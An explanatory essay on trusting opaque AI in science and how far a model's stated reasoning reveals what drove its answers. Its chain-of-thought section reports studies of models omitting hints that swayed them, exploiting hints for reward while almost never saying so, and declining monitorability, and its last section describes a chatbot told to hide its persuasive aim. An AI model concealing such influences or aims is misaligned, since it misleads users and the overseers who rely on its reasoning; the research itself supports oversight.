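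Biologists faced a similar question about credit that September. Anthropic announced on September 23 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

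Laboratory tests can show what an enzyme does regardless of who first proposed studying it, but the Copenhagen group's account affects how much of the discovery seems new and how much of it to credit to Claude. Finding the system from public data alone would be a different achievement from finding it using a specialist group's results. If Claude had those results, it might have supplied the decisive idea or only restated what the group had nearly worked out.

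A record of what the group gave Claude and what Claude added would help distinguish these possibilities without anyone having to interpret the model's weights. It might not reveal everything Claude had learned in training, but it would let other biologists compare Claude's suggestions with what the group already knew.

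## Can people know a result is right when they cannot see how it was found?

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how people arrive at an idea (the "context of discovery") from their reasons for believing it (the "context of justification"). If a chemist gets an idea from a dream, other chemists will still judge it by her experiments.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this distinction to neural networks. He argues that a network's opacity is harmless when scientists treat its output as a suggestion about what to investigate, but matters when they treat the output itself as the finding. In that case, the reasons for believing it may lie in a computation nobody can evaluate.

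### Suggestions and findings

Duede's main example of a suggestion comes from knot theory, which studies closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric and algebraic quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues suspected a connection between the two kinds, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

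They then measured how strongly each geometric quantity affected the network's predictions and found three that mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, revised it, and proved that for every knot K of a certain large class:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) ÷ inj(K)<sup>3</sup>

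Here σ is the signature, c is a fixed number, and vol and inj are two other geometric measures. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. The network gave the mathematicians a reason to look for a connection, but it plays no part in the proof, which would be just as valid if the network's predictions had been right by luck.

Duede's example of the opposite case is protein structure prediction. If biologists accept a predicted shape as the protein's actual shape, they have no separate proof that it is right. They can cite the network's record on other proteins, but Duede thinks a good record usually doesn't meet a scientific discipline's standard of justification.

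Other philosophers think a good track record is enough. Doboszewski and Elder describe computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it produces trustworthy ones most of the time. Scientists have often trusted instruments, such as microscopes, without fully understanding how they worked. AlphaFold 2's success in a blind contest is good evidence that its predictions are reliable, but it is weaker evidence for proteins unlike any in the contest. Biologists who can't inspect how the network reaches its predictions may find it hard to tell which proteins those are.

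### Images of black holes

Black-hole imaging falls between these two cases. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but they collect so little of the incoming signal that many different images would fit the data. An algorithm must fill the gaps using assumptions about what the image should look like. Astronomers publish the image as a finding rather than just a suggestion, but they can compare it with images that other methods produce from the same data.

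Astronomers have a practical reason to want faster algorithms. The Event Horizon Telescope's first image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, published in 2019, used data from 2017, and an image from the 2018 data did not appear until 2024. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could trust even a completely opaque algorithm for this work if they train it on data covering a wide range of physical possibilities, keep track of any bias that its design introduces, and test it on objects they have already studied by other means. For use beyond that range, its results must also agree with those of independent methods.

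A model's accuracy can depend on which data it was trained on. In cosmology, researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies, and it could use a single galaxy to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contained, to within about 10%. But a model trained on either of two sets of simulations failed on galaxies from the other. A good score on the set it was trained on would have given a false impression of how well the model would do on real galaxies.

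Doboszewski and Elder would accept an opaque algorithm for repeated observations of M87, since astronomers could check its images against those from established methods. They are more cautious about PRIMO, a machine-learning method that produced an image of M87 twice as sharp as the original from the same 2017 data. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes, and its image includes details finer than the telescope could resolve. Those details depend on the simulations being right, and no independent method can confirm them yet. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's own resolution, which is easier to compare with earlier images.

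PRIMO doesn't use a deep neural network, so the problem here has little to do with the opacity of machine learning. The problem would be more serious for the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, because no simulation of it has matched all eleven observations that astronomers tested it against.

### How much a check can do

A good check can make up for an unreliable source. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI system proposes 100,000 proofs, of which 5% are correct. A checking program and a human reviewer both accept every correct proof, but the program accepts 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones and the reviewer accepts 1 in 10.

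chance that an accepted proof is correct = correct proofs accepted ÷ all proofs accepted

| Who or what does the checking | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Chance that an accepted proof is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 5,000 | 95 | 98% |
| Human reviewer | 5,000 | 9,500 | 34% |
| Nobody, so every proof passes | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |

The same system produced all these proofs, and its inner workings are equally opaque in each row. Someone who relies on an accepted proof therefore trusts the check more than the system. The reviewer would match the program's 98% only if about 84% of the proposed proofs were correct before checking.

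The source still matters somewhat. If only 1 in 1,000 of the proposed proofs were correct, a proof that the program accepted would be about as likely to be wrong as right. A source can also make the check less reliable. Fields medalist Terence Tao told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, which helped reviewers spot bad work. AI systems write well even when they are wrong. According to The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he also said that their errors can be very subtle, though stupid once someone spots them.

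If polished writing led the reviewer in the example to accept 3 in 10 wrong proofs instead of 1 in 10, an accepted proof would be only 15% likely to be correct. Repeated attempts would also make errors more likely, since a system that sent the reviewer ten different wrong proofs of a false claim, each with a 1 in 10 chance of acceptance, would have a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. Tao told Live Science that requiring AI systems to write proofs in a formal language would in principle solve most of the problem. People would still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

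Many questions people ask chatbots have no check this good. A doctor who asks an opaque model for a diagnosis may have to start treatment before any test can confirm it, and a forecast for 2040 can't be tested until then. In the persuasion experiments, listeners' suspicions of dishonesty were almost unrelated to how many false claims they had heard. If people accept true and false claims equally often, as in the table's last row, the claims they accept are no more likely to be true than any others from the same source.

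### Is a computer proof an experiment?

Philosophers argued about trusting a machine's mathematics long before language models existed. When Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, the calculation was too long for anyone to check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem therefore meant accepting a further premise:

1. A computer reported that all 1,834 cases could be coloured with four colours.
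2. Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims.
3. Therefore, all 1,834 cases can be coloured with four colours.

The second premise is about a piece of equipment, so people can learn whether it is true only from experience. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem much as physicists know the result of an experiment. The theorem would then be an exception to the traditional view that mathematical knowledge is a priori, meaning justified by reasoning alone. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was not new, because mathematics had always been empirical in some sense.

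Tyler Burge disagreed with both in 1998, comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember that she proved a needed step that morning. She doesn't first test how reliable her memory is, and her published proof doesn't include a premise about it. Burge thought that she was entitled to rely on her memory unless she had a reason to doubt it, and that her knowledge of the theorem was still a priori. In his view, Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their method of reasoning for them.

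Burge's argument does not extend to every reliable source. He imagined a mathematical genius who is always right but whose explanations nobody else can follow. Others could believe the genius because of that record, but they wouldn't have the kind of justification that Appel and Haken had.

Duede and Davey think a neural network is like the genius. They imagine one that has learned to tell which maps can be coloured with four colours and has never made a mistake in testing. If it approved all 1,834 cases, mathematicians would have a strong reason to believe the theorem, but Duede and Davey think they would not have mathematical knowledge of it. A good test record is also weaker support than it sounds when a theorem depends on so many cases. A network that was right 99.9% of the time would make about two mistakes in 1,834 cases on average, and a single case that couldn't be coloured would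 make the theorem false.

### Too long to follow, or impossible to interpret

In his 2004 work on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a simulation epistemically opaque if people can't directly inspect and verify most of the steps between its starting point and its result. By that definition the four-colour computation was opaque, but only because it had too many steps. Appel and Haken still knew what the program was doing at every stage, which Duede and Davey call mathematical transparency. People might know which case a neural network was working on but not how it was evaluating that case.

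Duede and Davey use this difference to explain how people can gain knowledge from an opaque model. The model has to write its proof in a formal language so that a separate program can check it. Even if the proof were too long for anyone to read, people would know the theorem is true because they understand what the checker does. They wouldn't need to understand the proof or how the model found it. If a model reports a proof but can't produce it, people can rely only on the model's track record.

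A follower of Tymoczko could answer that people also need experience to know that the checker works. Duede and Davey accept that engineers have to test it, but they say the tests show only that the machine can carry out the reasoning, and the reasoning then justifies the theorem. This distinction may seem minor to someone who just wants to use the theorem. On either account, that person needs to find out whether the checking can be trusted, since a faulty computer would undermine the result. Duede and Davey leave open whether other sciences could build similar checkers.

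Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem gradually. According to Live Science, a simpler proof that still needed a computer followed in 1997, and a formally verified one in 2005. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that people were very upset about the original proof, but that the theorem is now in textbooks. He adds that in some papers with 20 authors, each author understands only their own part.

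### Knowing without understanding

A patient can know from her doctor that antibiotics won't cure influenza, even if she doesn't know why. Similarly, mathematicians who know only that a theorem is true can use it in other proofs, but they need to understand its proof to adapt the method to a different problem. Knowing only that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down doesn't give mathematicians a new toolkit for complicated fluid flows, but Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations probably would.

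De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that OpenAI's system answered the Navier–Stokes problem but didn't solve it. They distinguish a proof in the logical sense from a proof that mathematicians can understand and use, and count only the second as a solution. This is a demanding use of "solve", since mathematicians generally say that Appel and Haken solved the four-colour problem, even though their proof relied on a computer. But it identifies a kind of understanding that a formal check can't provide.

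Tao worries that AI systems will keep producing answers of this kind. Stuff (2026) quotes his concern about "the indiscriminate use of powerful solution-extraction tools" at the expense of broader understanding. He described the danger in a series of posts on September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, using Navier–Stokes as the example. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he imagined a company running an enormous automated search in private, which would technically solve the problem but add almost nothing to mathematics.

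He argues that mathematicians learn from the effort of solving a problem, including the attempts that fail. Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes him comparing AI to a machine that lifts weights for people at the gym, which leaves them no stronger. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) also quotes him saying that the problem was solved "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained", and of collaborations that might otherwise have formed.

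People can study a proof after a machine has found it, but James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in September that extracting any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University agreed that the proof didn't yet teach mathematicians much, but thought it could help the field after some serious rewriting.

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Campante expects demand for human mathematicians to grow, because knowledge is of little use if nobody understands it well enough to apply it. His evidence comes from an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers who had tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones trusted the news less afterwards, including the newspaper itself, but they visited it more often and were more likely to keep their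 subscriptions. Mathematicians may likewise become more valuable as guides to proofs that others can't judge, though a study of newspaper readers is only indirect evidence for that.

Studying a proof afterwards may also not teach people everything they would have learned by finding it. Tao told Metz that once a guide shows people a path to a hidden waterfall, they take it and spend less time looking for other paths. Someone also has to study the proofs, and in Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Tao says that the rush of AI results is hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work. The wait for a readable proof can also be long. Mathematicians have simplified and verified the original proof of the four-colour theorem, but after almost 50 years they still have none that a person can check without a computer.

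### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Scientists who use an opaque model usually want to understand part of the world, not the model. As Doboszewski and Elder explain, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the obstacle to this understanding is "link uncertainty", not the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about.

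One example fits Duede's argument well. Geophysicists had trouble predicting where an earthquake's aftershocks would occur. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583, and a neural network that researchers trained scored 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three of these, all related to stress and how materials give way under it, explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these three quantities relevant. The researchers never worked out what happened inside the network, but they learned something about earthquakes because they could connect its predictions to established physics.

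Without such a connection, people might learn little about the world even from a model they could read line by line. They could see which features of a photograph the model used to diagnose a skin disease and still not know whether those features were related to the disease.

Creel, by contrast, argues that the inputs and outputs of a completely opaque system are not enough to explain what it does. The two positions are compatible if Creel's claim is about explaining the system and Sullivan's is about understanding the world. But opacity can make the link harder to establish. In the cosmology example, researchers couldn't easily find out why a model trained on one set of simulations failed on the other, because they couldn't tell what it had learned.

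Sullivan's argument is also less helpful for mathematics. Mathematicians don't need evidence that a valid proof of the right statement is connected to its theorem. They still struggle to understand the Navier–Stokes proof because it is hard to read. They would not have this difficulty if an equally opaque model had written a clear proof.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing only against itself. Tao has said that it developed a kind of "sense of smell" for good positions without being able to explain them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of what it had learned and teach it to four grandmasters.

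The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much as interpretability researchers do with language models. They searched for directions associated with a planned series of moves, preferring those that involved fewer activations. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and use it to choose better moves, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

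They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept. The study had three stages:

1. Each grandmaster tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts.
2. The grandmaster saw the same positions again with the moves AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The grandmaster tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four chose AlphaZero's move more often at the end:

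| Grandmaster | Positions in each test | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth grandmaster solved one more position than before. Each player saw a different selection of concepts, and the study had no comparison group that tried both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement might therefore come from easier positions in the final test or from practice with this kind of puzzle.

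The players' comments are better evidence that they understood some of the ideas. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn to advance, then retreated it. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn gave White a target for an attack. In some variations, it also made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. This player initially found none of AlphaZero's plans in the four positions for that concept, but found two out of four in the final test.

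Another concept involved gaining space while accepting a loss of material. One grandmaster found the right move in an early position but missed part of the plan behind it, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later position. In the final test, some players mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest these players may have been drawn to familiar strategies.

Because AlphaZero didn't explain its moves in words, the grandmasters drew on a lifetime of chess knowledge to work out the reasons from examples the researchers had selected. The study therefore supports the hope that experts can learn from an opaque system after the fact, at least in a game where they already know most of the relevant ideas and each example fits on one board. It also relied on access to AlphaZero's internal activations, so outside mathematicians can't study the model behind the Navier–Stokes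 proof in this way unless OpenAI gives them similar access.

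## Does a model's stated reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Unlike AlphaZero, many language models write out a chain of thought before answering, which seems to explain the answer. Asked whether amoxicillin will cure influenza, a model might write that a virus causes influenza and amoxicillin acts only on bacteria, so the answer is no. Researchers often treat this as a traceable process. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

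The written reasoning may help produce the answer. The model processes "a virus causes influenza" as it generates the words that follow, and it might answer differently without that sentence. The reasoning may also omit something that influenced the model, such as the user's remark that a friend had recovered on amoxicillin. Or it may justify an answer the model reached in another way, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in a sum it had added differently. A single chain of thought can combine all three.

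Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is separate from accuracy, because every sentence about amoxicillin could be true even if none affected the answer.

### The hint test

Researchers usually can't observe directly what produced an answer, so they add an influence of their own and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

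1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model is asked which part of a bacterium penicillin attacks, and it correctly chooses the cell wall. Researchers then add a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is the cell membrane. If the model switches to the membrane and writes only about how penicillin makes membranes leak, its reasoning counts as unfaithful. If it writes that it will defer to the professor, its reasoning counts as faithful. If it sticks with the cell wall, the case is excluded because the hint had no visible effect.

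faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

If 30 answers switch and the reasoning for 12 of them acknowledges the hint, the rate is 40%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential early study of this question in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared models' answers to similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention it.

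Anthropic tested reasoning models with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so lack of space alone doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also found that when reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

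### Replications in 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model made little difference, but the type of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
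|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Young suggests that training encourages models to discuss rule-breaking openly but may discourage them from admitting that they deferred to someone. If so, a model's reasoning would reveal least about the influence of ordinary social pressure, which is probably more common in conversations than stolen answer keys.

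DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double its score in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for counting an acknowledgement was different. Scores also depend on the judge. When Young had two automated systems assess the same 10,276 cases, one rated 69.7% faithful and the other 82.6%. These percentages are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a model's reasoning leaves something out.

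Anthropic later said that the hint test no longer worked on its newer models because they rarely used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. A person designed the experiments, and an automated system ran them on thirty models. All thirty still followed some hints, though less often when the hint was wrong.

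The models were also more likely to acknowledge wrong hints than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the test. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and the model might have got it right on a second try without the hint. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly unaided, the gap fell to 19 points. Young describes a similar pattern in another study, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

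OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. But the researchers had to judge these models by summaries of their reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't show users the full chain of thought. They also had only summaries for Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's newest Claude models. A summary might leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned, and outsiders can't check.

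Users who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Too many things influence a model's computation for a few paragraphs to list them all. A doctor who explains a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms can be giving an accurate account even if she leaves out the colleague's remark that first made her think of the disease.

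If models omit hints only because they are summarising, other attempts at the same question might include them. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 chains of thought per question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one small Google model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a user normally reads one attempt, and a 13% chance of a mention in each attempt would be enough to produce at least one in about 90% of sets of 16. Extra attempts made little difference in the small models when the hint was a tag or a black square beside an option.

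A better experiment tested whether reasoning that never mentioned the hint still helped to change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava recorded the model's reasoning with and without the hint, then mixed the two versions of the question with the two versions of the reasoning. Here P is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hinted question, original reasoning) − P(plain question, original reasoning)

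indirect effect = P(plain question, reasoning written after the hint) − P(plain question, original reasoning)

If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the hint's indirect effect through the reasoning would be zero. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models in the main experiment. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence even when it didn't mention the hint.

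The reasoning therefore helps produce the answer, but it can still mislead a reader. In the penicillin example, a paragraph about leaking membranes might help push the model towards the wrong answer, and a reader would never learn that the professor's opinion had prompted the paragraph. Zaman and Srivastava give good grounds for not dismissing such reasoning as a sham, but they don't show that readers can use it to find out what influenced the model.

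The model used to check whether reasoning mentioned a hint was often wrong and missed about two-thirds of the real mentions. The researchers repeated two of their analyses using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### When the model has to write it down

A model has little reason to mention standard hints such as "the answer is (A)", because it can use them without writing anything. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that people should think of the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a confession. On this view, the chain of thought should be most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it.

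METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this by giving models math problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues that took some work to use. One clue, in a programmer's note, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. A model that gave the right answer had almost certainly used the clue.

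METR examined 21,272 attempts in which the models couldn't have used the clue without writing out their reasoning. The reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and the clue in only three of them.

This standard is more lenient than the hint test's. In METR's example, a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model could write that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7, and it would pass because it showed the calculation, even though it made up the dream. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues. A model's stated reasoning may therefore show what it calculated but not where it got the idea.

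Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing whether there had been a clue. It detected 99.3% of the attempts that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It would still raise many false alarms in a search for rare behaviour. If only one attempt in 100 used a clue, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. METR also gave the models instructions that made them use the clues reliably, and those instructions may have made them more open about doing so.

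In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. They took reasoning that had led a small model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, to a correct answer and changed one step, for instance by turning a 2 into a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

| Type of question | Accuracy without planted errors | Continuations in which the planted error led to a wrong answer |
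|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school mathematics, the model nearly always continued as if the error weren't there. The written steps affected its answers more as the questions got harder for it, but it still answered correctly 59% of the time on the hardest set.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu planted numerical errors in the school mathematics and verbal ones in the other questions. But when they planted verbal errors in the school mathematics, only 6.5% of continuations went wrong. Numerical errors in harder arithmetic led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. A model trained for reasoning was generally less likely to follow planted errors, so the pattern may be weaker in current systems.

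Both studies suggest that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Mistakes in the reasoning are then also more likely to affect the answer users receive. As models improve, they may no longer need to write out their reasoning for problems that require it today.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. In July 2025, a group of researchers warned that monitorability was not guaranteed to last, in a paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, among others (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

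### Do people explain themselves any better?

People also give mistaken accounts of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a survey in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

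Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. Instead, they give a plausible reason for the choice, such as the quality of the material.

The shoppers' answers resemble the model's paragraph about leaking membranes. In both cases, researchers knew about an influence because they had arranged it, but the explanation gave a respectable reason instead. Models may have learned to explain themselves this way from people, since their training text is full of human explanations.

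But the shoppers explained their choices afterwards, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. It is more like someone thinking aloud while solving a puzzle. In 1980, psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that what people say during a task can be good evidence of how they do it, even if the reasons they give later are not. METR's results with difficult clues fit this view.

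The shoppers also seemed unaware of the position effect, whereas a model that discusses a hint in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer has already put the relevant information into words, so it didn't omit the hint for lack of access to it. Developers could presumably train models to include it. Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times with different hints and without it remembering earlier attempts, which they couldn't do with a shopper. The comparison with people is therefore a reason not to expect perfect self-knowledge from models, but it doesn't justify accepting whatever explanation they give.

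### What interpretability can add

Researchers can check a model's stated reasoning against its internal computations. They did this for the addition example with circuit tracing, which takes a lot of work for each prompt. Faster methods must learn from labelled examples, and mistakes in the labels can make a method look better than it is. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict from Gemma's activations whether the model would ignore, correct or follow a planted error. The probes seemed 99.9% accurate at first, largely because the labels reflected which kind of error the researchers had planted. With better labels, accuracy fell to 75.0%.

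They then tried to change the model's behaviour by adjusting the activations that the probes relied on. Adjusting one pattern at a time didn't work. Adjusting eight together changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error, and only at the strongest setting. The probes could therefore help predict what the model would do, but they hadn't identified much of what caused it.

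Two studies from late 2026 show that this work is unsettled. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a system that translates a model's internal computations into words and uses those descriptions to detect unfaithful reasoning. The system needs access to the model's activations, so its developers tested it on models with public weights. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined whether a model's stated reasoning was more likely to mention an appeal to authority when the appeal had a larger measured effect inside the model. The correlation was practically zero (0.006). However, the researchers used only 30 cases, selected partly for their large effects, and they regard the question as unresolved.

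Interpretability can help researchers test a specific suspicion, for example that a professor's opinion swayed a model's answer. Researchers can't yet use it to certify that a chain of thought includes everything important, because they would have to know what else to look for.

In June 2026, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Robert West of EPFL in Switzerland warned that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that they also said AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and are getting better at modelling people's fears and needs while people understand the systems less and less. Their warning is an expert judgement, since there is no common scale for comparing understanding with ability. AI companies accept at least part of it. Axios' *Behind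 the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that leading developers admit they don't know exactly how their models think.

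## Do labels, explanations and source links help users judge what AI tells them?

Most people who use a chatbot can't inspect its internal computations, and many see at most a summary of its chain of thought. They have to judge an answer by what's on the screen, which may include a label saying an AI wrote it, an explanation, or links to sources. This information may change how people feel about the chatbot without changing what they believe. It may also make them doubt true and false answers alike. To judge better, people have to reject more wrong answers without a similar increase in the number of right answers they reject.

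### Labels that identify an AI

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that tested authorship labels on written messages with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, according to the 2025 preprint, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

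Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase with the AI label differed from the increase with no label by only 0.11 points, and a true difference of more than about 2 points is unlikely given the study's margin of error. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. The AI label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

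The label described the AI as an "expert", so a plainer or more sceptical label might have had more effect. The researchers also chose policies that few people had firm views on. Older readers did respond less favourably to messages labelled AI-written than to those labelled human-written.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar result for live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. In every group, 98% or 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no information. That can't explain the result for written messages, because only 31% of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written them.

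These results seem to conflict with de Wynter and Yuan's, in which listeners who knew that AI was involved reported changing their position about half as often as those who didn't. But that study was very small and relied on listeners' own reports, while the larger studies compared ratings before and after. It also used audio debates, and people may be more surprised to learn that a human-sounding voice is synthetic than that AI wrote a policy summary. The larger studies are better evidence about text, but they don't show how labeling a voice would affect listeners.

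Other research on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people's ratings of an argument's persuasiveness may not match how much it changes their views. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that conversations with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a person.

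Labels have a clearer effect on images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they modestly reduced belief in the claims AI-generated images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, which it isn't if an AI made it, whereas an argument for importing cheaper drugs can be equally good whoever wrote it.

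### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, how it would try to persuade people and an order to hide this aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They also silently argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party also made it less persuasive. Information about a speaker's motives may therefore matter more than information about whether the speaker is an AI.

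The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. People may have reacted more to the instruction to hide the aim than to the aim itself. Some may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to seem easily led.

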